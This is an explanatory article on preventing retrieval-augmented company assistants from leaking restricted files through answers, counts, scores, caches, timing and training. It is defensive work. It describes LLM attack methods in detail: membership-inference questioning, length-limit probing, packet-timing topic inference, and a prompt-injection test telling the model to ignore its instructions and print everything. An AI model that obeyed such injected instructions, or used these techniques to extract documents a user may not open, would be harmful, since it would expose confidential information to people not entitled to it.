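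More recently, *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of searching 50,000 documents belonging to 20 customers, stored in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the first, the system searched the vectors, looked up the documents' details in a separate table, and relied on application code to combine and filter the results. In the second, a single database query did all of this. The first method leaked another customer's documents in two of 1,000 queries, and the second leaked none. The second was also faster for searches limited to one customer and certain categories, reducing the typical time from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

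The two leaks came from a simulated bug in the application's filter, so 0.2% is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. A difference of two leaks in 1,000 queries could easily be due to chance. The better argument for *row-level security* is that the database attaches an access rule to a table and applies it to every query, so a programmer can't forget it. However, the query Budigi and Sirigiri print lists the customer as an ordinary search condition, which a programmer could still leave out. They also counted only leaked documents and didn't test whether counts, scores or response times revealed anything.

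Row-level security sometimes searches the data before checking permissions, as Espiritu and Cash explain. PostgreSQL can check the access rule first, but it then often has to read the whole table instead of using an index. To save time, it may search every row before checking permissions when the search uses a simple comparison such as "equals" or "less than". It classes these comparisons as "leakproof" because they have no directly visible side effects. Searching first caused the timing leak that exposed the patients' Social Security numbers.

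Espiritu and Cash's remedy, an index organised by clinic, works when a simple rule such as "same clinic" decides access. It may not work for rules that depend on complicated details of each record, and it slows searches by staff who are exempt from the rule. A company that relies on row-level security should therefore check the database's query plan, which lists the order of the steps, to see whether the database applies the access filter first.

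### Who should decide access

Filtering first works only if the permissions are correct. A language model often can't tell from a document's text who may open it. For example, someone in the company decided that the finance director may read the Heron merger plan and the sales director may not, but the plan doesn't include the reason for that decision.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a fixed gate between the model and the document store. An accountable person or body writes the policy, and ordinary software enforces it. The gate checks the requester's role, the setting in which they are acting, and the people whose records they are responsible for against the document's subject, sensitivity level and list of permitted roles. It refuses anything the policy doesn't clearly allow. It never reads the document or the question, so their wording can't change its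 decision.

The researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, including doctors, nurses, patients and IT contractors. If each person requests each document, the gate has to make 2,520 decisions. With human-written labels, every decision matched the policy, with 259 requests allowed and 2,261 refused.

Six language models, in seven configurations, then wrote the labels. They chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate wrongly allowed between 9 and 64 of the 2,520 requests and wrongly refused between 26 and 100. A company that counted only wrongful releases would have picked GPT-5.4, which caused the fewest, but it also caused the most wrongful refusals.

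Each configuration labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs. A majority vote of the five runs hardly helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful releases, more than any single run.

One person wrote the reference labels, and another expert might have disagreed with some of them. That makes the accuracy figures less reliable but doesn't affect the evidence of instability, which comes from comparing each model with itself. Newer models would probably label sensitivity better, but they would still have to guess at decisions that aren't in the text.

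Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft descriptions of each document, while an accountable person approves the list of who may read it. They haven't tested this combination, but it gives the model the task it did best. For the Heron plan, the company secretary could approve the five names, and the system could refuse everyone until then.

Their design could still leak information through auxiliary signals. A search component with access to all the embeddings picks the candidates before the gate checks them, so a hidden file could take a permitted file's place. The researchers point out that ranking can leak information, but they didn't measure it. The design also lets developers choose whether to tell the model why the gate withheld a document. For the Heron plan, developers should not tell the model, because it could repeat the explanation to the user.

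### A rule for each field

Once the permissions are right, the company needs an *allow-list*, which names every field that may leave the system. Each entry should state what data the field comes from and who may receive it. The allow-list for a company assistant might look like this:

```
FIELD           COMPUTED FROM                     WHO MAY RECEIVE IT
answer          files the user may open           the user
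notice          fixed text                        everyone
sources         files given to the model          the user
results_found   the final source list             the user
label           files given to the model          the user
chat_title      the question and the answer       people who may read both
run_log         everything the system did         auditors cleared for every file used
anything else   -                                 nobody
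```

The last line matters most when software changes. Suppose the company's supplier releases an update that adds a summary of the model's reasoning to each response. An allow-list removes the summary until someone has determined where it comes from and decided who may see it, whereas a list of forbidden fields would let it through to every user. The company's server has to remove it, since users can read anything that reaches their browser.

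The middle column is easy to neglect, but without it the rule for `results_found` would also allow a count of every matching file in the company.

A file's permissions also have to apply to anything the system makes from it. The safest rule is that a person may read a summary only if they may read every file used to make it. Suppose the assistant summarizes the Heron plan, which five people may open, together with a salary file that eight people in HR may open. If the HR director is the only person in both groups, only the HR director may read the summary. The same restriction should apply to the summary's title, its link preview and any stored copy. If the company later removes someone's access to the plan, that person should lose access to the summary too.

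This rule can make information harder to use over time. A report based on 30 files might have no permitted readers, even if it contains nothing sensitive. Staff would then be strongly tempted to copy the text into an unprotected email. A workable policy must therefore let an authorised person review the report and open it to more people.

### The same question from two people

Suppose the finance director, who is one of the five people on Project Heron, and a junior sales employee both ask, "What is Project Heron?" Three files match:

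- the merger integration plan, which the five may open
- a proposal for directors' pay after the merger, which only the chair and the HR director may open
- the May newsletter, which everyone may open and which has an article about herons on the office pond

In the old system, the model reads all three files, with an instruction to keep secrets, and the software then removes forbidden titles from the source list. The new system searches only permitted files and applies the allow-list. The employee's record changes as follows:

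| Field | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "I'm not allowed to discuss Project Heron." | "In the files you can open, I found only a newsletter article about herons." | The model hasn't received the secret files, so it has nothing to hide |
| Notice | None | "This answer uses only files you can open." | The same text appears under every answer |
| Results found | 3 | 1 | The count now comes from the final source list |
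| Sources | [3] May newsletter | [1] May newsletter | The old number showed that two sources were missing |
| Label | Highly Confidential | General | The old label came from the secret files |
| Relevance | 0.33 | Removed | The system had divided each score by the merger plan's, which was the highest |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Removed | The employee doesn't need it, and its source was unclear |
| Guardrail | Intervened | Removed | It showed that the question had touched on something sensitive |
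| Input tokens | 9,200 | Removed | A short newsletter article wouldn't use 9,200 tokens |
| Chat title | "Heron merger enquiry" | "Project Heron question" | The new title uses only the question and the permitted answer |

The employee's new record would be exactly the same if nobody had written the merger plan or the pay proposal. The system can't remove its response time from the record, but that time should no longer depend on the secret files if the search skips them completely.

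The finance director's record changes too, because a senior job doesn't give someone access to everything:

| Field | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary of the merger plan, with an uncited sentence about directors' pay | A summary of the merger plan | The finance director may not open the pay proposal |
| Results found | 3 | 2 | The pay proposal no longer counts |
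| Sources | [1] Merger plan, [3] May newsletter | [1] Merger plan, [2] May newsletter | The gap revealed a hidden file |
| Label | Highly Confidential | Highly Confidential | No change, because the merger plan has this label |
| Chat title | "Merger with Aldermoor", visible to the director's whole team | The same title, visible only to the five | The title now has the merger plan's permissions |
| Phone notification | "Your Aldermoor summary is ready" | "Your answer is ready" | Other people may see the phone |
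| Stored answer | In a cache shared by all staff | Available only to the five | The answer draws on the merger plan |

The system also removes the relevance, confidence, guardrail and token fields from the output the finance director sees. It could safely show some of them, since they now depend only on files the director may open, but removing them for everyone gives the company fewer rules to maintain.

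### Releasing part of a secret on purpose

Sometimes a person needs one fact from a file they can't open. For example, the IT team may need to know that the sales software will be offline on 14 March without learning that the company is merging it with Aldermoor's. Security researchers call deliberately releasing such a fact *declassification*.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses declassification to limit what an AI agent learns. When the agent requests a protected document, a trusted gateway keeps the text and returns a reference number and a short summary. For an invoice, the summary might contain the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent can plan with the summary and pass the reference number to other tools, but it can't use the number to open the invoice. If it proposes emailing the invoice, separate software checks that the policy allows that exact email before fetching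 and sending the document.

Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep at most eight items from any list and about 512 characters from any text field. They also replace details such as email addresses and account numbers with temporary codes. The gateway issues new codes for each read, so a code can't link one summary to another.

Ma and Schmid also work out how much an observer could learn from a series of summaries. Suppose the secret is one of two possibilities. For each read, let Δ be the largest difference between the two possibilities in the probability of any set of summaries. If Δ is 0, the summary reveals nothing about which possibility is true, and if Δ is 1, it always reveals the answer. After m reads, the observer's advantage is at most

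Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ,

plus a tiny amount for the chance of guessing a valid reference number. If each read has a Δ of 0.05, six reads have a total of 0.3. An observer who starts with even odds could then identify the secret at most 65% of the time. After 20 reads, the total reaches 1, and the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

The sum is an upper limit on the leak. If the system returns the same stored sentence every time, for example, a second read reveals nothing new. So for the IT team, having someone on Project Heron approve one sentence about the outage would be safer than having a model write a new summary for each person who asks.

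The summaries themselves can reveal sensitive details. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of documents that differed in one sensitive detail, and the summaries differed for 35 pairs. The summary always changed when the detail was free text within the first 512 characters. It never changed when the detail was an email's sender, because the gateway replaced the address with a code. If the Heron plan names Aldermoor in its opening paragraph, a single read would disclose the merger partner. A length limit only controls how much text leaves the store, so someone still has to decide which facts may leave.

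In attacks from the AgentLeak benchmark, SecureClaw cut the share of scenarios with a leak from 94% to 3%. Of the 16 scenarios that still leaked, 15 did so in the final answer. In a smaller test with 24 attacks, five sets of messages between agents leaked information with the reference numbers switched off, and none did with them on. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, an old model, so other models might leak more or less in their final answers. SecureClaw protects only the fields that someone has marked as sensitive, and Ma and Schmid found that leaving some sensitive fields unmarked increased leakage.

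### Permissions that lag behind

A correct rule can fail if the system applies it to an old copy of the permissions. Suppose a lawyer leaves Project Heron at 9 a.m., but the assistant's index doesn't copy the new permissions until midnight. For 15 hours, the assistant can still answer the lawyer's questions about a plan they can no longer open.

Most public evidence about such delays comes from companies with something to sell. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* compares Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, using tests from May 2026. It warns that products keeping their own copy of a company's files may apply permissions from the last time they updated that copy. The warning is credible despite its source, because a copy doesn't reflect later changes until it is updated. Microsoft doesn't report how long the delays lasted.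 In the basic test, where the user had no access to a file, none of the four products opened it.

Microsoft's most striking result comes from a site it had restricted to certain groups. The user had permission to open a file there but wasn't in any of those groups. Copilot replied that the file wasn't accessible, while Claude confirmed that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. Microsoft presents this as a weakness of its competitor, but its own search was still showing such files to blocked users at the time, and it didn't announce a fix until July. If the metadata came from that search, as it may well have, both the search and Claude contributed to the leak.

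Microsoft also reports that its competitors ignored a data loss prevention policy, but this is not very surprising because Microsoft had set up the policy to block Copilot.

Copilot has also had delays, according to Goldberg's *How We Discovered an Attack in Copilot's File Permissions*. After a user lost access to a file, Copilot could still reveal details from it, probably because it hadn't yet received the new permissions. Goldberg says Microsoft has since fixed the problem. The post doesn't report how long the delay lasted or how often the method worked, and Goldberg's company, Knostic, sells protection against this kind of leak. Microsoft and Knostic have opposing interests, and each describes the same kind of fault in someone else's product, so the fault is probably common.

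Putting everything in one database can shorten the delay. In Budigi and Sirigiri's test, the separate tables were out of sync for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each update, while the combined table changed everything at once. Few companies can move all their files into one database, but the others can check permissions with the original source whenever someone asks a question. If this check finds that the lawyer has lost access to a file, the system should repeat the search without it, because just deleting the file from the results would bring back the problems of post-filtering.

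### Shared caches

Many assistants save answers for reuse. If the system files each answer under the question alone, the merger summary it generated for the finance director will go to the next person who asks, "What is Project Heron?" Even a permission check that works perfectly won't prevent this, because the system returns the saved answer without running the check.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the security of AI systems that connect to outside tools, recommends turning off cache sharing between users, dividing document stores by customer, or tagging stored items by customer. It describes the small loss of efficiency as usually worthwhile for sensitive data. But a customer tag wouldn't protect the Heron plan, because the finance director and the sales employee work for the same customer.

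Inside a company, the system could let people share saved answers only if they have exactly the same permissions, and delete an answer when the permissions on any of its sources change. Even then, an unusually fast reply could reveal that a colleague had recently asked the same question. A separate cache for each person would prevent this, but the system would more often have to generate the same answer twice.

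### Documents that mix open and secret facts

A wrong label is dangerous because the gate enforces the label as written. If someone marks the Heron plan "General" and opens it to all staff, pre-filtering will deliver it to any of them who asks. Refusing access to unlabelled files helps with missing labels but not wrong ones, so a second person should check the permissions on high-harm files.

Some documents don't suit any single label. In Thornton and colleagues' test, the errors in sensitivity level were concentrated in records that contained both medical and financial details. A company handbook might have 40 pages that every employee needs and one paragraph about a planned redundancy scheme. Restricting the whole handbook would make the assistant much less useful, and opening it would reveal the scheme.

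*SD-RAG* removes the sensitive parts of such documents after the search and before the main model writes its answer. The data owner writes rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". A language model applies the relevant rules to the retrieved text by masking sensitive phrases or rewording the passage. This model doesn't receive the user's question, so a user can't instruct it to ignore the rules.

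The researchers tested the method on 20 invented articles with two small open models. The privacy score is the average share of relevant rules that an answer complied with, and completeness measures how much of the permitted information the answer included. In the attack, the user told the model to ignore its instructions and print everything it had received.

| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
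|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the answering model to keep secrets | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rewording the text first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Masking phrases first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Masking phrases first worked far better than trusting the answering model, but the resulting answers still broke about one rule in six, even without an attack. The real figure could be higher because the test looked for particular words and would miss a secret the model had phrased differently. Larger models would probably remove sensitive details more reliably, although the researchers didn't test any. The method also needs at least one extra model call per question, which slows answers.

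The system still searches the unredacted text, so a hidden paragraph can affect which passages it finds. The user's question may also suggest what a mask covers, as it can with placeholder titles.

This kind of redaction is reasonable for customer complaints and similar records, where an occasional name in an answer would do limited harm. For a merger or a redundancy scheme, the author should move the secret paragraph into a separate file with its own permissions. The assistant can then search the other 40 pages for everyone, and search the secret file only for people allowed to open it.

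## How to test for leaks, and what can still be inferred

A company can check its policy by running two copies of its assistant that differ only in one restricted record. Suppose only one copy's document store includes the Heron plan. A tester signs in to both with the sales employee's permissions, sends the same questions in the same order, and compares every component of the outputs. A repeatable difference means the plan affects something the employee can observe, so the system violates noninterference.

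### Setting up a paired test

Both copies need the same model, settings and other files, and should start with empty caches and no chat history. Building the second store from scratch is safer than copying the first and deleting the plan. Liu and colleagues cite research in which deleted vectors stayed in a search index, and an attacker could turn them back into text until the index was rebuilt. If traces of the plan remain in both copies, both may leak in the same way, and the test will show no difference.

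The tester should record everything that reaches the employee's browser, including token counts, error codes and response times. The tester should ask some questions that name the plan and some that only describe its subject. Other questions should be about unrelated matters, because a hidden file can also change the scores of ordinary results.

The tester also needs evidence that the test could have found a leak. The finance director's account should get different answers from the two copies. If it doesn't, the plan was probably never in the index. The tester can also deliberately create a leak, such as by showing the unfiltered result count, and check that the comparison catches it. Without such checks, the tester may credit the defence when the attack was too weak to succeed anyway. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, a program for turning vectors back into clinical notes scored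 only 0.009 out of 1 against an unprotected system, so a score near zero against the protected system was little evidence that the protection worked.

### How many runs a random model needs

A result count should be the same on every run, so a few repeats are enough to confirm a difference. Answer text varies by chance, so rare leaks take many runs to find. Suppose the assistant names Aldermoor in 1% of its replies to a question when the plan is in the store, and never otherwise. The chance of missing this in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. For a leak that appears in 0.1% of replies, the tester needs about 3,000 runs.

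Comparing two rates can take even more. If p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates of the two copies, the number of runs each copy needs is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real difference. The tester needs about 290 runs per copy to distinguish a refusal rate of 30% from one of 20%, and about 6,500 to distinguish 22% from 20%.

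The tester can avoid much of this work by giving both copies the same random numbers, as in Alpay and Alpay's proof. If the plan has no effect, the replies should then match word for word, although rounding on a busy server can still cause small differences.

Checking many output components creates false alarms. With 50 questions and 12 components, the tester makes 600 comparisons, and about 30 will look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% level. The tester should repeat any suspicious comparisons with new runs before calling them leaks.

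Comparing fields separately can also miss a secret that they reveal only in combination. To check for this, the tester can train a program to guess which copy produced each complete response. If it does better than 50% on responses it hasn't seen, something in them depends on the plan. A score well below 50% is also a warning, because anyone could reverse the guesses. For this reason, *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an attack's accuracy is from 50% in either direction.

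### Why a passed test is not a proof

A test that finds no leaks can still miss rare ones. If the tester sees none in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. With only 100 runs, a system that leaks 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of passing. At that leak rate, an assistant that answers 20,000 similar questions a day would leak about 100 times daily.

Repeating a paired test doesn't cover questions that the testers didn't think to ask. A real observer can choose each question after reading the previous reply, and a software update can add a new field the day after the test. A paired test can therefore prove that a system leaks, but it can't rule out leaks. To rule them out, the company needs an argument about which data the system uses, and it can use the test to check whether the software behaves as that argument implies.

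### Clean citations and leaking answers

A similar comparison can show whether a system stops using information after someone withdraws permission. *Deletion Isn’t Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) describes such an audit, called Forgetting-by-Design. It separately measures whether withdrawn documents still appear in search results or citations, and whether answers still state withdrawn facts.

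The distinction matters because companies usually restrict access to whole documents, but an answer can disclose individual facts from them. In one of the paper's examples, a document says that Alice and Bob are colleagues and that Alice has a medical condition, which a new policy forbids disclosing. When a user asks who Bob is, the system answers correctly but adds Alice's condition. The citation looks legitimate because the document also contains permitted facts.

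Tavakoli and Sanderson tried the audit on a system that searched Wikipedia with BM25 and wrote answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their questions came from FEVER, a collection of factual claims linked to Wikipedia pages. They sent the system the same questions before the withdrawal, after deleting the withdrawn pages and rebuilding the index, and with the old index plus a filter that removed those pages from the results.

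The test included 1,000 questions about withdrawn facts and 8,268 control questions about pages that remained available. Without the controls, a system that refused every question would get a perfect score.

| Measure | Before withdrawal | After deletion | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that stated the withdrawn fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Questions the model declined to answer | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
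| Share of its answers that had a citation | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Search quality on the control questions, out of 100 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

For search quality, a question scores 100 if the right page comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on down to tenth place.

Deletion prevented most disclosures, but not all. More refusals explain only a small part of the improvement, since disclosure also fell from about 19% to 0.7% of the questions the model answered. The difference between deletion and filtering is small enough to be due to chance.

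The researchers checked that the withdrawn pages had disappeared from the search results in both later states. An auditor who looked only for those pages would probably have passed the system, even though some answers still contained the facts. For example, one search returned only permitted pages, but the model still gave a person's withdrawn birthplace, without a citation. After deletion, only about 60 of the model's roughly 735 answers cited anything, so checking citations would have revealed little about the rest. Tavakoli and Sanderson therefore recommend checking whether the permitted text given to the model supports each sensitive claim, which works even without a citation.

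The drop from 52.3 to 40.4 on the control questions is not good evidence that filtering must harm permitted searches. The paper attributes the drop to weaker pages taking the place of the removed ones. But removing pages from a ranked list can only move the remaining pages up, so the right page should have kept its place or risen. The filter may have removed some permitted pages too, or the drop may have another cause.

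Tavakoli and Sanderson present their numbers as an illustration, and one small model answering questions about Wikipedia can't show how often a company assistant would leak. Their method is more useful, because a company could run the same questions from a lawyer's account before and after the lawyer leaves Project Heron. It could also compare scores, counts and response times, which their audit didn't cover.

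### Finding a document through the answers alone

Suppose a system removes every title, score, count and label, but still lets the model read the Heron plan when the sales employee asks a question. The employee has a leaked draft and wants to know if it is genuine. They can ask about details in the draft and check how closely the answers match. This is membership inference from answer text, and four recent studies show that it can work very well.

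*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Interrogation Attack, in which the observer asks 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions based on the candidate document. Another language model works out the right answers from the document. The observer adds a point for each correct reply, subtracts a penalty for each "I don't know", and divides by 30. With a penalty of half a point, 24 correct replies and two "don't knows" give a score of 0.77, while nine correct replies and 15 "don't knows" give 0.05. The higher score suggests that the system has the document.

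*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a document is in the store by varying the maximum reply length, which some interfaces let users set. A longer reply has room for more detail. If the document is in the store, the extra detail tends to match it, so the answer improves faster as the limit rises than it would if the document were missing. By default, the observer asks the same question at 14 limits, from 10 to 270 tokens.

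*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) turns each document into an exam of 28 questions in four formats, including multiple choice and fill in the blank. The questions cover details that are hard to guess, such as numbers, names and exact definitions. A system that scores at least 62.2 out of 100 probably has the document.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses open questions, whose answers contain more information than a "yes" or "no". A separate model checks whether the candidate document supports each sentence of the reply, so a correct paraphrase counts but a vague remark on the same topic usually doesn't.

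All four studies tested 1,000 stored documents and 1,000 that were not stored from each collection, so guessing would be right half the time. Three used the same collections of medical and scientific papers. Li and colleagues used medical conversations, news stories and two sets of general questions. The table shows all four studies' results for an observer with no similar documents to practise on.

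| Study | Queries per document | Accuracy | Stored documents found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 30 | 84–96% | 26–91% |
| Li and colleagues | 14 | 67–91% | Not reported |
| Guan and colleagues | 28 | 98–99.9% | 91–99.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 73–97% | 31–91% |

The ranges come from different models and collections, so the table doesn't rank the attacks exactly. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with the Interrogation Attack, allowing five questions for each, and theirs did better in 11 of 12 tests. The five-question limit favours the method designed for it. Li and colleagues' attack can also work with fewer queries. In one test, an observer with a practice system reached 94% accuracy with two queries and 96% with 14.

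The last column matters most to someone searching for rare documents. Suppose an observer tests 1,000 candidates, of which only ten are in the store. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten of the others will look like matches. An attack that finds 91% of stored documents will add about nine correct matches, so nearly half of all matches will be real. An attack that finds 26% will add only two or three, so most matches will be wrong. The sales employee with a single draft has more reason to believe a match, because a rumour has already made the plan's existence plausible.

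Naseh and colleagues found that many false alarms came from questions the model could answer without the document, or from similar documents in the store. A false alarm caused by a similar document may still expose a company secret. If the draft isn't in the store but a later version is, the employee's conclusion that the merger is real will still be correct. The method works less well for very short or generic documents, which don't contain enough distinctive details.

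### Defences that leave the document in place

Filters for suspicious questions mostly failed because the questions looked normal. Naseh and colleagues tested two detectors, which flagged 1% and 5% of their questions. Three filters in Guan and colleagues' tests let through at least 99.7% of the exam questions.

Studies disagree on how much rewording replies weakens the Interrogation Attack. Li and colleagues found that it made the attack no better than guessing, while Guan and colleagues found that it lowered the attack's accuracy only from 98% to 96%. The results probably differ because the rewriting in Li and colleagues' test replaced "Yes" with words such as "Affirmative", which a person would have understood but the attack's scoring program didn't recognise. Rewording had little effect on Li and colleagues' own method or on the exam questions.

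Random noise can weaken attacks, but it can also make answers much worse. Noise based on differential privacy lowered the score of Nguyen and colleagues' attack from about 0.99 to 0.91 on two collections, where guessing would score 0.5. When Choi and colleagues used noise with ε = 2, the share of general-knowledge questions the system answered correctly fell from 73% to 26% on one set and from 27% to 3% on another.

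Choi and colleagues' own defence, Mirabel, looks for questions that match one document unusually closely and hides that document from the model. It calculates the similarity between the question and each of the n documents. Leaving out the highest value, it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest, then sets the threshold at

μ + σ√(2 ln n) + 2.97σ / √(2 ln n).

The threshold is roughly the level that the highest of n ordinary similarities would exceed 5% of the time. With 1,000 documents, a mean similarity of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.75. If the Heron plan scores 0.93, Mirabel removes it and the model answers from the remaining documents.

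In Choi and colleagues' tests, Mirabel cut the Interrogation Attack's average accuracy from about 85% to 53%, with only a small loss of correct answers to general questions. But when Nguyen and colleagues tried it with ordinary questions about medical and scientific papers, it wrongly flagged 52% to 88% of them. People often ask about a particular document. A finance director who asked a precise question about the Heron plan, for example, might lose access to the file they needed.

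Naseh and colleagues argue that a system can hide which documents it has only by answering badly when it has the right document or answering well when it doesn't. This is a problem if everyone may use the documents but nobody may know which ones are in the store. The problem doesn't arise for a file an employee has no right to use, because the assistant doesn't need to give them a good answer from it.

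Full pre-filtering for that employee therefore removes the document's influence and avoids the dilemma. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this. When they switched off retrieval but kept the same questions, their attack scored between 0.48 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Pre-filtering is less drastic than switching off retrieval, because the model can still read every file the employee may open.

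### Recovering facts without copying text

Liu and colleagues showed, in a test of a filter against copying, that an observer may not need a draft of the document. They compared several defences on four small open models, using 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three questions about hidden facts in each.

Without a defence, the models copied passages of at least 20 tokens in 64% to 89% of the cases where the rules forbade quotation. The eight-token filter cut this to 0.0%, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B (95% confidence interval 37% to 61%) and 31.7% from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The replies also contained enough information to identify the exact source document 42.5% of the time.

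The filter did what its designers intended. It might suit a publisher whose subscribers are allowed to learn facts from a book but not to copy its chapters. It would do little to protect the Heron plan, because the secret is a fact that the model can express in thousands of ways.

Few published tests would have revealed this difference. Of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey, only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, while 51 allowed a single question. Only 16 covered an attacker with an authorised account, such as a curious employee. The most common test material was general-knowledge questions, where there is little to protect.

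Nevertheless, 108 of the 118 papers reported that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to easy tests, which researchers usually designed for their own defences. Liu and colleagues also raise serious concerns about 72 papers that gave no measure of uncertainty for their results. A company choosing a product should therefore ask what the vendor measured and whether the attacker could ask a follow-up question.

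### Response length and timing

Every user can observe the length and timing of a reply, even when no other signal is available. If the assistant reads a long restricted plan before refusing to discuss it, the refusal may arrive later than a refusal about a project that doesn't exist. An access policy can limit this leak by keeping the plan out of the prompt. It can also exclude the plan from the search, to avoid the timing leak that Espiritu and Cash found.

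Adding a random delay only makes the difference in response times harder to measure. If the plan adds 0.1 seconds and the random delay has a standard deviation of one second, an observer needs about 1,600 requests of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Holding every reply until a fixed time works better, but it makes simple questions as slow as difficult ones. When testing response times, the company should alternate between the two copies of the system so that busy periods affect both equally.

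Li and colleagues' attack uses a length limit that the user controls, so a company can weaken the attack by setting a fixed limit. Users could still ask for a shorter answer in their prompt, but the researchers didn't test this.

Encryption hides the words of a chat from someone watching network traffic, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many assistants send each reply a few tokens at a time, so the packets form a pattern. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft trained programs to recognise a conversation's topic from this pattern, and tested them on 28 language models. For many of the models, the programs found 5% to 20% of the conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, and flagged no conversations about anything else.

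The observer might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network, and needs no account with the assistant. Pre-filtering doesn't help, because the leak comes from a conversation about the merger that the finance director is allowed to have. An access policy can list packet size and timing as signals to protect, but it can't keep packets from someone who intercepts them, so protection has to come from how the service transmits its replies. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Waiting to send the whole reply at once would hide the timing of the tokens, but not the total length.

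### What the model already knows

Pre-filtering controls what the model reads when someone asks a question, but not what it learned in training. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's birthplace example, Llama-3 had probably seen the fact in training, so deleting the Wikipedia page from the store couldn't guarantee that the model would stop repeating it.

For the Heron plan, the risk depends on who trained the model and on what data. A standard model from an outside supplier has probably never seen the plan. If the company has trained its own version on all its internal files, the plan can affect answers to every employee, including those the access control list bars from reading it. The simplest remedy is to keep restricted files out of the training data. A company that needs a model trained on them should limit that model to people who are allowed to read all of them.

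A paired test can miss this leak. If both copies use the same trained model, both may name Aldermoor, and the tester will see no difference. Asking the questions with retrieval switched off can show that the model has learned the secret, but not from what source. To measure the effect of training on the plan, the company would have to train one model with the plan and one without, which is often too expensive.

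Tavakoli and Sanderson's audit treats any statement of a withdrawn fact as a failure, even when permitted evidence supports it. Noninterference allows the statement if the model learned the fact elsewhere, such as from a newspaper. The audit's stricter rule makes sense when a court has ordered a service not to repeat someone's criminal record, but it would also stop an assistant from telling employees about a merger that newspapers have already reported.

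A model that has never seen the merger plan may still infer it from permitted files. An open calendar might show six meetings with Aldermoor, a travel policy might mention its head office, and a job advert might ask for experience of combining two sales teams. A better model is more likely to connect these clues. The company can look for them by asking the assistant about a merger from an ordinary employee's account and checking which files it uses. It can then restrict the calendar or reword the advert.
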